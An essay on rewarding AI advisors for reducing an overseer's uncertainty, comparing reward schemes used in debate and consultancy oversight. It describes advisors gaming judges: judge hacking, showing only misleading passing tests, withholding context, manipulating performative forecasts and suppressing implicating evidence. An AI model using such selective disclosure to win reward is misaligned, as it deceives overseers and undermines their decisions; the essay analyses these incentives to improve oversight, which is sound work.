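# Rewarding AI advisors for reducing an overseer's uncertainty rather than for final correctness

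## What an AI advisor could be rewarded for

An AI advisor is a system whose statements help someone else decide a question, such as whether a contract does what the client asked for or whether a computer program works. Developers train it with a numerical reward, which makes the rewarded behaviour more likely next time. Most training rewards the advisor for giving either the right answer or an answer that the grader approves of. A less familiar option rewards it for how its advice changes the listener's beliefs, and in the simplest form for how much the listener's uncertainty falls. This option needs no answer key, which makes it interesting for questions that nobody can settle yet, but it gives the advisor just as much reward when the listener becomes sure of something false.

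### Grading work that the grader can't check

Much of the behaviour of current chatbots comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. These ratings can be inconsistent, systematically flawed or incomplete, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). In a variant of the method, a second AI model does the rating. Developers can skip the rater where a machine can check the answer, as with a mathematics problem that has a known solution. But Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind post about a paper of the same title, that nearly every task has some part that no such check covers. Code should be maintainable as well as able to pass its tests, and a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens (the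 word fragments that models read and write), far more than a person can grade quickly. For creative writing or experimental design, developers still rely on expert labels and on ratings by other models, as Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*.

Final correctness can be very hard to grade. In an example from Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a legal contract runs to several thousand pages, and expert lawyers would need so long to confirm that it does what the client wanted that even one grade would cost too much. Guessing the grade can do harm. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) warn in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if the people who give feedback can't tell true outputs from false ones, training will teach models to sound truthful whether or not they are. Training also needs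 the reward soon after the attempt, but the right answer may become known only when the contract reaches a court, or never.

Scalable oversight is the general problem of how people can supervise systems that may be better than they are at most of the skills involved. Several proposed solutions have shown progress in limited experiments. Nobody has documented a frontier AI company using one in production, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026).

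### Judges, debates and consultancies

The *judge*, or overseer, is the person or weaker model that receives the advice and then gives a verdict or a probability. An *advisor* is any AI whose statements the judge receives. The *ground truth* is the correct answer, whether or not anyone knows it yet. The judge's probabilities before the advice are the *prior*, and those after it are the *posterior*. In Michael and colleagues' experiments, human judges recorded both. A judge who had seen only the question and two possible answers might start at about 50% for each and end at 70% and 30%.

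In a *debate*, two AIs argue against each other in front of the judge, while in a *consultancy* one AI argues for one answer unopposed. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of training on human feedback. A coin toss decides which of two answers the consultant must defend, so half the time the judge hears a case for a false answer. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) also tested *open consultancy*, in which the consultant picks its own answer. Open consultancy is the fairer comparison with debate, because making a consultant defend an answer it would reject makes consultancy look artificially weak.

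*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced debate as a training method. Two agents see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human then decides which of them "gave the most true, useful information". The judge is told to assess information, but the agents are rewarded for winning a zero-sum game, so each maximises its probability of winning.

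"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that the expedited passport service takes only two weeks. Each reply informs the traveller and also helps the speaker win the debate. But even if the expedited service had closed, Bob would gain by mentioning it as long as he expected Alice not to know that it had closed.

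Irving and colleagues linked winning a debate to informing the judge by conjecturing that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Where the conjecture holds, the honest debater wins, so a reward for winning can serve as a reward for informing. They treated the conjecture as an empirical question, and listed among their reasons to worry that training superhuman AI to be convincing "sounds dangerous". Eight years later, Brown-Cohen and Kenton are fairly relaxed about the gap between winning and informing. They liken the critic in their debates to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts. They accept that it may lie because, after training, they keep only the first debater's opening answer. That is reasonable if the aim is to train a better problem solver, but much less so if the critic's job is to leave the judge well informed.

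### Five rewards

A *correctness reward* depends on whether the advisor's own answer matches the ground truth, and involves no judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used one as a benchmark in mathematics, where a program compared the model's final answer with a reference answer and gave a reward of 1 or 0. They kept the reference answers out of their other training runs, reasoning that anyone who had such answers for a real task would train on them directly and wouldn't need a judge.

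An *agreement reward* equals the probability the judge finally assigns to the side the advisor argued for. In the other runs of that study, a judge model voted eight times on each solution. If six votes went to the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and its critic received 0.25. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) describes the limiting case of a judge who believes whatever the advisor says. This judge will usually be right because current models mostly tell the truth, but the advisor would get the same reward for lying.

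A *belief-movement reward* rewards the advisor for how far it moves the judge's probability in either direction, so the advisor has no side to defend. Katja Grace's *How to buy a truth from a liar* describes an early form, in which you pay someone every time they change your mind. Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020) proposes training an adversary to shift a human's opinion as far as possible from what another model had predicted. This kind of reward is odd from the standpoint of debate, because Irving and colleagues wrote that debate isn't working if each new statement still swings the judge to the other side at the end.

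An *uncertainty-reduction reward* is based on how much the entropy of the judge's belief falls. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. For a yes-or-no question, it is highest when the judge gives each answer a 50% chance and zero when the judge is certain of either answer.

An *information-gain reward* pays for the improvement in the judge's accuracy between prior and posterior. A proper scoring rule measures that improvement. It pays for a stated probability, and the expected payment is highest when people state what they really believe. This reward is easy to confuse with one for reducing entropy, and *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026), a paper on training models to look things up, uses "information gain" for both quantities. In the paper's theory, the term means a fall in entropy. In training, the reward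 depends on the probability of the correct answer, which is possible only because the training questions come with answers.

| Reward | What the payer needs | Earliest payment |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | The advisor's answer and the ground truth | When someone has the ground truth |
| Agreement | The judge's posterior or verdict | As soon as the judge reports |
| Belief movement | The judge's prior and posterior | As soon as the judge reports |
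| Uncertainty reduction | The judge's prior and posterior | As soon as the judge reports |
| Information gain | The judge's prior and posterior, and the ground truth or a later stand-in for it | When the truth or the stand-in arrives |

*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) also distinguishes cases with ground truth from cases without it. A proper scoring rule can price information when ground truth is available, but otherwise the price has to come from a human evaluator, who may well know less than the seller.

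The three rewards that need no ground truth still depend on the judge reporting its beliefs honestly. Michael and colleagues got judges to report their real beliefs by ranking them with a proper scoring rule, which required the experimenters to know the answers. When nobody knows the answer, the judge's reports have to be trusted or checked some other way.

### A program with a bug

Suppose that a judge must say whether a program is correct and, after one reading, is 60% sure that it is. The advisor knows of an input that makes the program fail, and can show the judge either that input or a set of genuine tests that the program passes. Seeing the failure would make the judge nearly certain that the program is wrong, while seeing the tests would make the judge much more confident that it is right.

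A correctness reward favors declaring the program wrong, but the advisor gets the same reward whether it shows the judge the bug, the tests or nothing. Whoever assigns the reward also has to know about the bug already. If the answer key consists of those same passing tests, the advisor gets the reward for calling the program correct.

If an advisor is rewarded when the judge agrees with it, the evidence it shows depends on which side it argues. An advisor assigned to defend the program will show the passing tests. An advisor that can choose will argue for whichever verdict it can make the judge more confident in. Here that is probably "wrong", because one reproducible failure is conclusive and a batch of passing tests isn't. If the judge can't follow the failing case, the advisor might earn more reward by showing the tests.

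A judge at 60% can move down by 60 points but up by only 40, so a reward for belief movement also favours showing the bug. This is partly luck, because if the judge had started at 30%, rightly suspicious, a convincing set of tests could have moved the judge further than the bug. If each movement is rewarded separately, the advisor can also earn two rewards by showing the tests first and then the bug.

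An uncertainty-reduction reward depends on how much surer the judge becomes, regardless of which answer the judge favors. A judge who is 95% sure that the program works and a judge who is 95% sure that it doesn't have the same entropy, so the advisor will pick whichever exhibit makes the judge surer. The reward can also penalize weak evidence for the truth. A hint of the bug that lowers the judge's confidence that the program works from 60% to 50% is good information, but it lowers the advisor's reward because the judge has become less certain.

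Under an information-gain reward, the advisor is rewarded for giving the hint as well as for pointing out the bug, and is penalized for presenting the tests, which would make the judge more confident that the broken program works. But the reward can't be calculated until somebody establishes that the program is broken, and that may not happen until it fails in use.

### Paying before anyone knows

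The case for basing rewards on the judge's beliefs is strongest when the advisor can help with a question but can't settle it. In the contract example, a second AI that finds a flaw in a few lines gives the lawyer something quick to check, though the AI may not know whether the other thousands of pages are sound. A reward for a correct verdict on the whole contract gives the AI no credit for finding the flaw, whereas a reward based on the judge's beliefs can credit it the same day. Open-ended research consists largely of questions like this, and it remains unclear whether debate and the other well-known oversight proposals work on them, according to *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026).

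Sometimes the most useful thing an advisor can tell a judge is that the question is still open. Irving and colleagues wanted judges to reward an agent that admits ignorance and argues successfully that the ignorance is justified. A reward for reducing uncertainty would instead penalize an advisor for lowering an overconfident judge's confidence to 50%.

The other worry is that an advisor can manufacture certainty. Brown-Cohen and Kenton remark that convincing a judge model to give a high reward is often easier than solving the task. Winning reward by exploiting the judge's errors is called *judge hacking*, and an advisor can do it without lying. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that the framing of truthful evidence can shape how an overseer interprets it.

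Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh give a numerical example in which nobody says anything false. A buyer thinks an event is 10% likely. The seller has a striking fact that would raise this to 40%, and some context that would bring it back down to 20%. If the buyer sets the price right after reading, the seller earns more by disclosing the fact and withholding the context. Paying the seller for how far the buyer's belief moves creates the same incentive, because the fact alone moves it 30 points and the fact with context moves it only 10. If the payment were for reducing uncertainty, the seller would do best to say nothing, because the buyer is less certain at either 20% or 40% than at 10%.

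In the program example, an advisor can use the seller's trick by showing the judge only the passing tests. When the advisor is rewarded, the judge's two probabilities are the same as if the program were sound and the advisor had helped. Irving and colleagues, discussing judges who can't follow a debate, wrote that "honest ignorance is fine; successful lies could be disastrous". A judge who stays at 60% will probably ask for more testing, while one who has reached 95% will probably release the program.

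## Measuring what a judge has learned

A judge who goes from 60% to 95% sure that a broken program works has learned something false, so a good measure of learning should be negative. Statisticians developed suitable tools in the 1950s to score forecasters who state probabilities. The same tools show when a fall in uncertainty is a fair proxy for learning, and when an advisor can reduce uncertainty without helping the judge learn.

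### Scoring a stated probability

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a stated probability and the eventual outcome into a score. A linear rule, which gives the judge a score equal to the probability they assigned to the true answer, encourages them to overstate whatever they think is most likely. A judge who believes a program is 70% likely to work expects a score of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 for saying 70%, but 0.7 for claiming to be certain it will work. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, reject the linear rule for this reason, despite its intuitive appeal.

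Under a *proper* scoring rule, a judge cannot raise their expected score by misstating a belief, and under a *strictly* proper one, every misstatement lowers it. The best-known examples are the Brier rule and the logarithmic (log) rule. Let r be the probability the judge states for "yes". The Brier score is the negative of the squared error, which is −(1 − r)² if the answer is yes and −r² if it is no. The log score is log r if the answer is yes and log(1 − r) if it is no. Under both rules, the judge scores zero for assigning probability 1 to the correct answer and less than zero otherwise.

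Suppose that the judge really believes p. Under the Brier rule, the expected payment for stating r is

−p(1 − r)² − (1 − p)r² = −(r − p)² − p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on what the judge states. The term before it is a fine for misreporting, which disappears only when r = p. Under the log rule, a judge who states r instead of p gives up, in expectation,

p log(p/r) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − r))

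This loss can't be negative. In natural logarithms, the first term is at least p − r and the second is at least r − p, because ln x is never more than x − 1. These two bounds add up to zero. The loss is zero only when r = p.

The same algebra applies when the advisor's reward is the change in the judge's score. An advisor that believes p expects the largest reward when the judge ends at p, whatever the judge believed before, because the score of the judge's prior is fixed and subtracting it doesn't change the incentive. If the advisor thinks a question is a coin toss and the judge is 90% sure, the advisor does best by talking the judge down to 50%. This incentive is the main attraction of an information-gain reward, and none of the rewards that work without ground truth provides it.

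Small changes to the formula can make a proper rule improper. Weather forecasters often divide their improvement over a reference forecast by the improvement a perfect forecast would have made, so that they can compare places where the weather is easy to predict with places where it is hard. Gneiting and Raftery warn that these "skill scores" are generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper, although the benefit of gaming the Brier version shrinks as the number of independent forecasts grows. The choice between the Brier and log rules also matters, because the Brier penalty never exceeds 1, while the log penalty has no limit and is infinite when the judge gives the truth a probability of zero. A developer who trained on the log rule would probably have to cap the penalty.

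### Entropy, divergence and the truth

For a yes-or-no question, the entropy of a belief p is

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

Entropy is measured in bits when logarithms are taken to base 2, and an even chance has an entropy of one bit. Entropy is also the negative of the log score that an honest judge expects to earn. An uncertainty-reduction reward, H(prior) − H(posterior), is therefore the score the judge now expects minus the score the judge expected before, so it depends only on the judge's beliefs.

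It's also possible to grade both beliefs by what the judge thinks now. Let q be the prior and p the posterior. Someone who believes p expects the move from q to p to improve the log score by

p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from prior to posterior, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. It is the same expression as the penalty for misreporting, with the old belief in place of the false report, so it is never negative. A judge who uses the new belief to evaluate the change will therefore always see it as an improvement, even if the judge has been misled.

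The information-gain reward instead scores both beliefs against the ground truth. If the program is broken, the reward is log(1 − p) − log(1 − q), which can be positive or negative.

In the program example, the program is broken, but the judge starts with a probability of 0.6 that it works. Seeing the failing input lowers this to 0.2 rather than zero, because the judge thinks the program may never have been meant to handle that input. Seeing the passing tests would raise it to 0.95. For comparison, a more confident judge starts at 0.9 and drops to 0.5 on seeing the bug.

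| What the judge sees | Belief that the program works | Fall in entropy | Kullback–Leibler divergence | Gain in log score on the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bug | 0.6 to 0.2 | 0.25 bits | 0.48 bits | +1 bit |
| The passing tests | 0.6 to 0.95 | 0.68 bits | 0.48 bits | −3 bits |
| The bug, when overconfident | 0.9 to 0.5 | −0.53 bits | 0.74 bits | +2.32 bits |

Showing the judge the bug doubles its probability for the truth (that the program is broken) from 0.4 to 0.8, a gain of one bit. Showing it the misleading tests cuts that probability from 0.4 to 0.05, an eighth of what it was, which is a loss of three bits. Yet an advisor rewarded for reducing the judge's entropy gets nearly three times as much for the tests as for the bug.

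The divergence doesn't distinguish the exhibit that informed the judge from the one that misled the judge. It is 0.48 bits for both, so if whoever rewards the advisors asked the judge afterwards how much each exhibit had helped, the two answers would be practically the same.

With the overconfident judge, the uncertainty-reduction reward is minus half a bit, even though the advice raises the judge's log score on the truth by 2.32 bits, the largest gain in the table.

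### When a fall in entropy does track learning

Entropy would be a strange thing for information theorists to care about if it had so little to do with information. The connection holds on average. Subtract the fall in entropy from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and what remains is

(q − p) × (log q − log(1 − q))

For a given prior, this gap is a fixed number times the drop in belief. A Bayesian judge here means one who updates by the rules of probability and knows how the advisor selected the evidence. Such a judge can't expect their belief to rise or fall on average, because if they expected to hold a higher belief later, they should already hold it now. So q − p averages to zero over everything the judge might have seen, and so does the gap. The expected fall in entropy then equals the expected divergence, which for this judge also equals the expected gain in log score on the truth.

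Suppose an impartial tester checks the program using a routine the judge understands. The judge's probability that the program works ends at 0.95 with probability 8/15 and at 0.2 with probability 7/15, for an average of 0.6. The fall in entropy, the divergence and the gain on the truth all average 0.48 bits. One in 15 broken programs still passes the tests, but the judge has already allowed for these misleading results.

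If the tester is replaced by an advisor that is rewarded for the fall in entropy and can find a batch of passing tests for any program, the advisor will always show passing tests. If the judge still reads them as the tester's results, its probability that the program works will always rise to 0.95, and the advisor will always receive 0.68 bits, more than the tester's average. But four programs in ten are broken, so the judge's log score on the truth will be 0.80 bits lower on average than if it had heard nothing. A judge who understood that the advisor would show passing tests whether or not the program worked would stay at 0.6.

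*Quantifying Information and Uncertainty* (Frankel and Kamenica, 2019) shows that the average fall in uncertainty is an unbiased estimate of what an information source is worth. This gives some support to the argument that the occasional lucky deception averages out over many thousands of training questions. But Frankel and Kamenica assume that the people who learn from the source update correctly and that the source stays the same. Training an advisor on the estimate changes the source towards whatever lowers entropy most.

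A judge's uncertainty can also fall without the judge learning anything when the advisor isn't acting strategically. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models people who treat an AI's recommendation as independent of what they already know, even when both rest on the same evidence. Say that a judge starts at 50%, reads a test report and moves to 75%. An AI that has read the same report then recommends release, and the judge, counting this as fresh evidence of equal strength, moves to 90%. Entropy has fallen by another 0.34 bits although the judge has learned nothing new, and the judge's expected log score has dropped by 0.13 bits. In the model, whether the AI helps depends on how much its evidence overlaps with the person's. With little overlap, even people who make this mistake gain from the AI, but with a moderate amount, a weak AI makes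 their decisions worse. With a lot of overlap, it is always better to leave the decision to one of them alone, the person if the AI is weak and the AI if it is strong.

### What evidence is worth to someone who must act

A judge may learn a lot and still gain nothing of practical use. *Reflections on information and information value* (Sheridan, 1995) contrasts two measures. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, measured information by how much it reduces uncertainty about an event. In 1966, the decision analyst Ronald Howard measured the value of information by how much more a person can gain by acting with it than without it.

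The value of evidence before the judge sees it is the payoff the judge can expect from choosing after seeing it, minus the expected payoff from the best choice available now. Its value after the judge sees it is the expected payoff from the new best choice minus that from the old one, both calculated with the judge's new belief. The value before seeing the evidence is the average of the value after seeing it, taken over everything the evidence might show.

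Suppose that releasing a working program scores 1, releasing a broken one scores −1, and holding the program back scores 0. The judge should release the program whenever its belief that the program works is above 0.5. At the starting belief of 0.6, releasing has an expected score of 0.2. The bug lowers the belief to 0.2, where releasing has an expected score of −0.6. The judge now does better by holding the program back, so the bug is worth 0.6. The passing tests raise the belief to 0.95 and lower entropy by 0.68 bits, but they are worth nothing because the judge would have released the program anyway. The impartial tester's routine finds a bug 7 times in 15, so its expected worth before anyone runs it is 7/15 × 0.6 = 0.28.

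The result reverses when the stakes change. If releasing a broken program loses 9 instead of 1, the judge should release only when the probability that the program works is above 0.9. At 0.6, the judge would hold the program back even without seeing the bug, so the bug has no immediate value. The passing tests now raise the probability above 0.9, and after seeing them the judge would put their value at 0.5. But the program is broken, so acting on them actually loses 9.

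The expected value of evidence can't be negative for someone who uses it properly, because they could always ignore it. Amin and colleagues treat this value as an upper limit on the benefit that real people get from a source, since people may misread or overweight what they see. They also link it to the scoring rules. If the decision is to state a probability and it is scored with the log score, the expected value of a source equals the expected fall in entropy. If the decision is to estimate a number and it is penalized by squared error, the expected value equals the expected fall in variance.

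An advisor's value also depends on what the judge already knows. Amin and colleagues define the *marginal* value of an AI as the extra reduction in loss beyond what the person could achieve alone. This can be far below the AI's standalone value when the AI mostly repeats what the person knows. It can also be far above it, as in their example of a very rare disease that a doctor treats only above some threshold of confidence. Neither the doctor's observations nor the AI's analysis can reach the threshold alone, so each is nearly worthless without the other, but together they may justify treatment. If the AI were rewarded for changing the judge's decision, it would get credit here only if its analysis happened to come last.

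### Which measures match a decision

Someone designing a reward may not know what decision the judge will face. The economists Frankel and Kamenica call a measure of information *valid* if, for at least one decision problem, it equals the value of the evidence as judged after seeing it. They call a measure of uncertainty valid if it equals what a person loses by not knowing the answer in at least one such problem.

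"Quantifying Information and Uncertainty" (Frankel and Kamenica, 2019) proves that a measure of information is valid exactly when it is never negative, is zero for evidence that leaves the belief unchanged, and has an expected total that doesn't depend on the order in which someone reads the evidence. A measure of uncertainty is valid exactly when it is zero at certainty and concave, which means that evidence can't raise it on average.

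Each valid measure of uncertainty is paired with a particular measure of information, so that the expected fall in uncertainty equals the expected amount of information. For the log rule, entropy is paired with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For the Brier rule, p(1 − p), from the derivation above, is paired with the squared distance between prior and posterior. Mixing measures from different pairs breaks the equality.

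The plain distance between prior and posterior isn't valid, which counts against the simplest belief-movement reward. Suppose a judge is at 50% and the advisor can reveal the answer. Revealing it at once moves the judge by 50 points. If the advisor first gives a fair hint that leaves the judge at 75% or 25%, and then reveals the answer, the judge moves by a total of 62.5 points on average, so the advisor earns a quarter more for the same information. With squared distance, both routes earn the same average reward.

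The fall in entropy isn't valid either, at least for a single piece of evidence, because it can be negative. It does pass the test of order, because the rewards add up to the starting entropy minus the final entropy no matter how the advisor divides the evidence.

Choosing among valid measures means choosing which decisions matter. For yes-or-no questions, Frankel and Kamenica show that any decision problem is equivalent to a collection of simple ones, each with a single cutoff like the 0.5 or 0.9 in the program example. The Brier rule weights every cutoff equally. The log rule weights a cutoff at r by 1/(r(1 − r)), so a cutoff at 99% counts about 25 times as much as one at 50%. That suits a judge who must be almost certain before acting, such as one deciding whether to release something dangerous. For a judge who will go with whatever seems more likely than not, only the cutoff at 50% matters,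 so evidence that moves the belief from 49% to 90% is very useful, but evidence that moves it from 51% to 90% is useless.

Frankel and Kamenica also show that the valid measures are the only payment schemes that never give a seller a reason to delay. In their model, however, the seller must eventually reveal everything, and the buyer pays only for explicit, verifiable information. An AI advisor can leave things out permanently. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's seller, for example, has a fact that raises the buyer's belief from 10% to 40% and some context that would bring it back to 20%. Under the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is a valid measure, the seller earns 0.45 bits for the fact alone and 0.06 bits for the fact with its context. Scoring against the truth reverses the order, because a seller who knows that 20% is the right figure expects to lose 0.07 bits by giving only the fact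 and to gain 0.06 bits by giving both.

### When advice changes the answer

Scoring against the truth has its own flaw, because the proofs of honesty above assume that nothing anyone says about the outcome can change it. That holds for whether a program contains a bug, but not for whether its release will go smoothly, since the judge may respond to the advice by delaying the release. The statistician I. J. Good's classic argument that free evidence is always worth having rests on a similar assumption, which *The Value of Knowledge* spells out, that gathering the evidence can't affect the state of the world. According to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025), the mathematician John McCarthy stated the assumption openly for scoring rules in 1956.

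Researchers call a prediction *performative* if it influences its own outcome. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers withdraw their money if the forecast is alarming. In the example, a forecast of 10% makes a run 10% likely, and the same holds for 60% and 90%, so an honest AI could give any of the three forecasts.

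The Brier rule favours some of them over others. An honest forecaster who believes p expects to score −p(1 − p), which is −0.24 at 60% but only −0.09 at 10% or 90%. The outcome is easier to predict at the extremes, so the rule rewards pushing it there. With the formula that Oesterheld and colleagues use for the readers' reaction, the best-scoring forecast is that a run is certain. That forecast makes a run about 95% likely, so it is inaccurate as well as harmful. Every strictly proper rule has the same bias, because an honest forecaster's expected score is a convex function of the belief and so peaks at certainty.

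Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest. For yes-or-no questions, they can construct scoring rules that keep the error as small as they like, but these rules are impractical because they make accuracy exponentially more important at some probabilities than at others. With three or more possible outcomes, no rule can keep the error arbitrarily small. In simulations with five outcomes and randomly generated reactions, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the real probabilities was 0.10. These were toy models with linear reactions, so the number is only a rough guide. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, found the same kind of incentive to misreport in a model of yes-or-no forecasts, and constructed a simple class of rules that removes it in that model.

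An advisor with an information-gain reward has a further incentive to make surprising things happen and announce them first. It is rewarded for improving on the judge's prior, and a badly wrong prior leaves more room for improvement. If the judge thinks a bank run is 10% likely, the advisor earns 0.15 bits by ensuring that no run happens and convincing the judge of this, but 3.3 bits by causing a run and convincing the judge that it will happen.

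A predictor can still gain by misreporting when it is asked for a separate forecast for each action the judge might take, as Hudson (2025) shows in *Joint Scoring Rules*. Suppose an intensive-care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. If the unit asks for a single forecast, no answer can be accurate, because a forecast above 70% brings care that lowers the risk to 20%, and any other forecast leaves the risk at 90%. The best-scoring forecast is exactly 70%, so the patient gets no extra care. If the unit instead asks for one forecast with care and another without, the predictor does best by stating 90% without care and something above 90% with it. Extra care then looks useless, so the patient doesn't get it, and the predictor scores well because the outcome without care is easy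 to predict.

Hudson solves this by having two or more predictors compete. Each earns its own proper score minus the average score of the others. Steering the unit towards a more predictable outcome would raise all their proper scores equally and leave their rewards unchanged, so a predictor can gain only by being more accurate than the others. Hudson proves that in equilibrium the decision-maker takes the action they would most prefer, and in toy experiments this kind of training also removed manipulation that a model had already learned. Like debate, the scheme is zero-sum, but the predictors compete over accuracy on the outcome, not over the judge's verdict. The main theorem assumes that every predictor knows the true probabilities, and the scheme still needs an outcome to score predictions against.

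Boeken and colleagues propose removing the reward for predictability from the score. In the Brier formula, this means keeping the penalty for misreporting, −(r − p)², and dropping −p(1 − p), which favours events with probabilities near 0 or 1. But nobody observes p, only whether the event happened. If one forecast covers two independent outcomes with the same p, multiplying the two errors together gives an unbiased estimate of (r − p)². The hospital could do this with two similar patients, but the newspaper cannot because it has only one bank to observe.

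## What a self-interested advisor reveals

An advisor with a stake in the verdict will choose its evidence to influence that verdict, and a sensible judge will expect this. Economists have worked out how much the judge can still learn, which depends heavily on whether the advisor must commit, before seeing the facts, to what it will disclose, and on how well the judge accounts for the advisor's motives.

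### The prosecutor's investigation

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the standard example. A prosecutor wants a conviction, and a judge wants to reach the right verdict. Both initially think the defendant is 30% likely to be guilty, and the judge will convict if that probability reaches 50%. The prosecutor chooses what to investigate, including which forensic tests to run and what to ask expert witnesses, and must by law report the full outcome.

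If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge always acquits. A perfect investigation would lead to a conviction in 30% of cases. The prosecutor can get more convictions with an investigation that implicates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it implicates 30 guilty and 30 innocent ones and clears the other 40. An implicated defendant is then exactly 50% likely to be guilty, so the judge convicts all 60, while knowing that only 30 of the 100 are guilty. The judge reasons correctly and knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

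| Investigation | Convictions | Correct verdicts | Judge's expected entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 70% | 0.88 bits |
| The prosecutor's choice | 60% | 70% | 0.60 bits |
| Full disclosure | 30% | 100% | 0 bits |

The prosecutor's investigation lowers the judge's expected entropy from 0.88 to 0.60 bits. The judge is certain in the 40 cleared cases but less certain than before in the other 60, where entropy rises to 1 bit. A manipulated judge can therefore be better informed on average than one who heard nothing. But the information does not improve the judge's decisions. The judge is right 70% of the time, the same as if they had acquitted everyone, and the mistakes are now 30 innocent people imprisoned instead of 30 guilty people freed.

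### When full disclosure pays best

Kamenica and Gentzkow solve the prosecutor's problem with a graph. A Bayesian judge's beliefs must average out to the prior. They show that this is the only constraint, because every spread of beliefs with that average results from some investigation. Choosing an investigation therefore amounts to choosing how to spread the judge's beliefs.

A graph of the prosecutor's payoff against the judge's belief shows the best payoff the prosecutor can get. If the evidence will move the judge to one of two beliefs, the prosecutor's average payoff is the height, at the prior, of the straight line joining those two points on the graph. The best possible payoff is the height of the highest such line at the prior. Here the graph is a step, at 0 for beliefs below 50% and at 1 from there on. The best line runs from the bottom left corner to the top of the step, and its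 height at a prior of 30% is 0.6. Economists call this method *concavification*, because the highest lines together trace out the smallest concave function that is never below the graph.

The shape of the payoff now settles how much the sender discloses. If the graph is concave, no line rises above it and the sender may as well stay silent. If it is convex, every line between two points lies above the graph, and the longest one, from certain innocence to certain guilt, is the highest. To see why, let f be a convex payoff, q the prior and p the posterior. Convexity means that

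f(p) ≤ (1 − p) f(0) + p f(1)

When we average both sides over everything the judge might hear, the p on the right becomes q. The sender's expected payoff is therefore at most (1 − q) f(0) + q f(1), which is the expected payoff from full disclosure.

Entropy is concave, so the fall in entropy from prior q to posterior p, H(q) − H(p), is convex in the posterior. An advisor rewarded for reducing uncertainty therefore does best by disclosing everything. In the courtroom, it would earn 0.88 bits per case for full disclosure and 0.28 for the prosecutor's investigation. The same result holds for variance or any other concave measure of uncertainty. It also holds for a single reward based on how far the judge's belief moves from the prior, because that distance is convex too.

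An agreement reward gives no such incentive. If the reward equals the probability the judge assigns to the advisor's side, its graph is a straight line, so under the same assumptions every disclosure policy earns the advisor the same average reward. If the reward depends on the verdict, its graph is a step function, like the prosecutor's.

An AI advisor could have a stake in the verdict as well as a reward for reducing uncertainty. Suppose the court gives the prosecutor a bonus worth λ convictions for each bit of entropy removed. The misleading investigation then earns 0.6 + 0.28λ and full disclosure earns 0.3 + 0.88λ, so full disclosure earns more when λ is above one half. No intermediate plan does better than both. A large enough reward can therefore outweigh a bias, but usually nobody will know how strong the bias is.

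Investigating also takes effort. In *Costly Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2013), the prosecutor bears a cost proportional to the entropy that the investigation would remove from an even-odds belief. At a moderate cost, the best plan leaves the judge believing that guilt is either 15% or 50% likely and wins a conviction in 43% of cases, because the cost of proving anyone innocent beyond doubt is too high. At a high cost, the prosecutor doesn't investigate. A reward for reducing uncertainty is roughly this cost with the sign reversed, so it could lead an advisor to do research it would otherwise skip.

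### Evidence chosen after the fact

Full disclosure is the best policy only if the advisor commits to a disclosure rule in advance and the judge is a Bayesian who knows the rule. Kamenica and Gentzkow think commitment is realistic in some settings. The US Supreme Court requires prosecutors to hand over material evidence that favours the accused, and leading medical journals accept only clinical trials that researchers registered before enrolling anyone.

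It's less clear that an AI advisor can commit to a policy. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) counts fixing a model's weights and deploying it as a commitment. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) rejects the assumption that AI advisors can commit, because they speak after seeing the relevant facts and cannot bind themselves to a policy that outsiders can verify. The second view seems closer to the truth for training. Fixed weights do determine a policy, but a judge can allow for that policy only if it knows what the policy is. During training, the advisor's policy keeps changing, while the judge may go on reading evidence as it always has.

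Suppose an advisor runs the prosecutor's investigation and is rewarded by how much the entropy of the judge's belief falls. If the result clears the defendant, its reward is 0.88 bits. If the result implicates the defendant, its reward is −0.12 bits, because the judge's probability of guilt rises from 30% to 50%, where uncertainty is greatest. Once the advisor has seen an implicating result, it would rather not report it.

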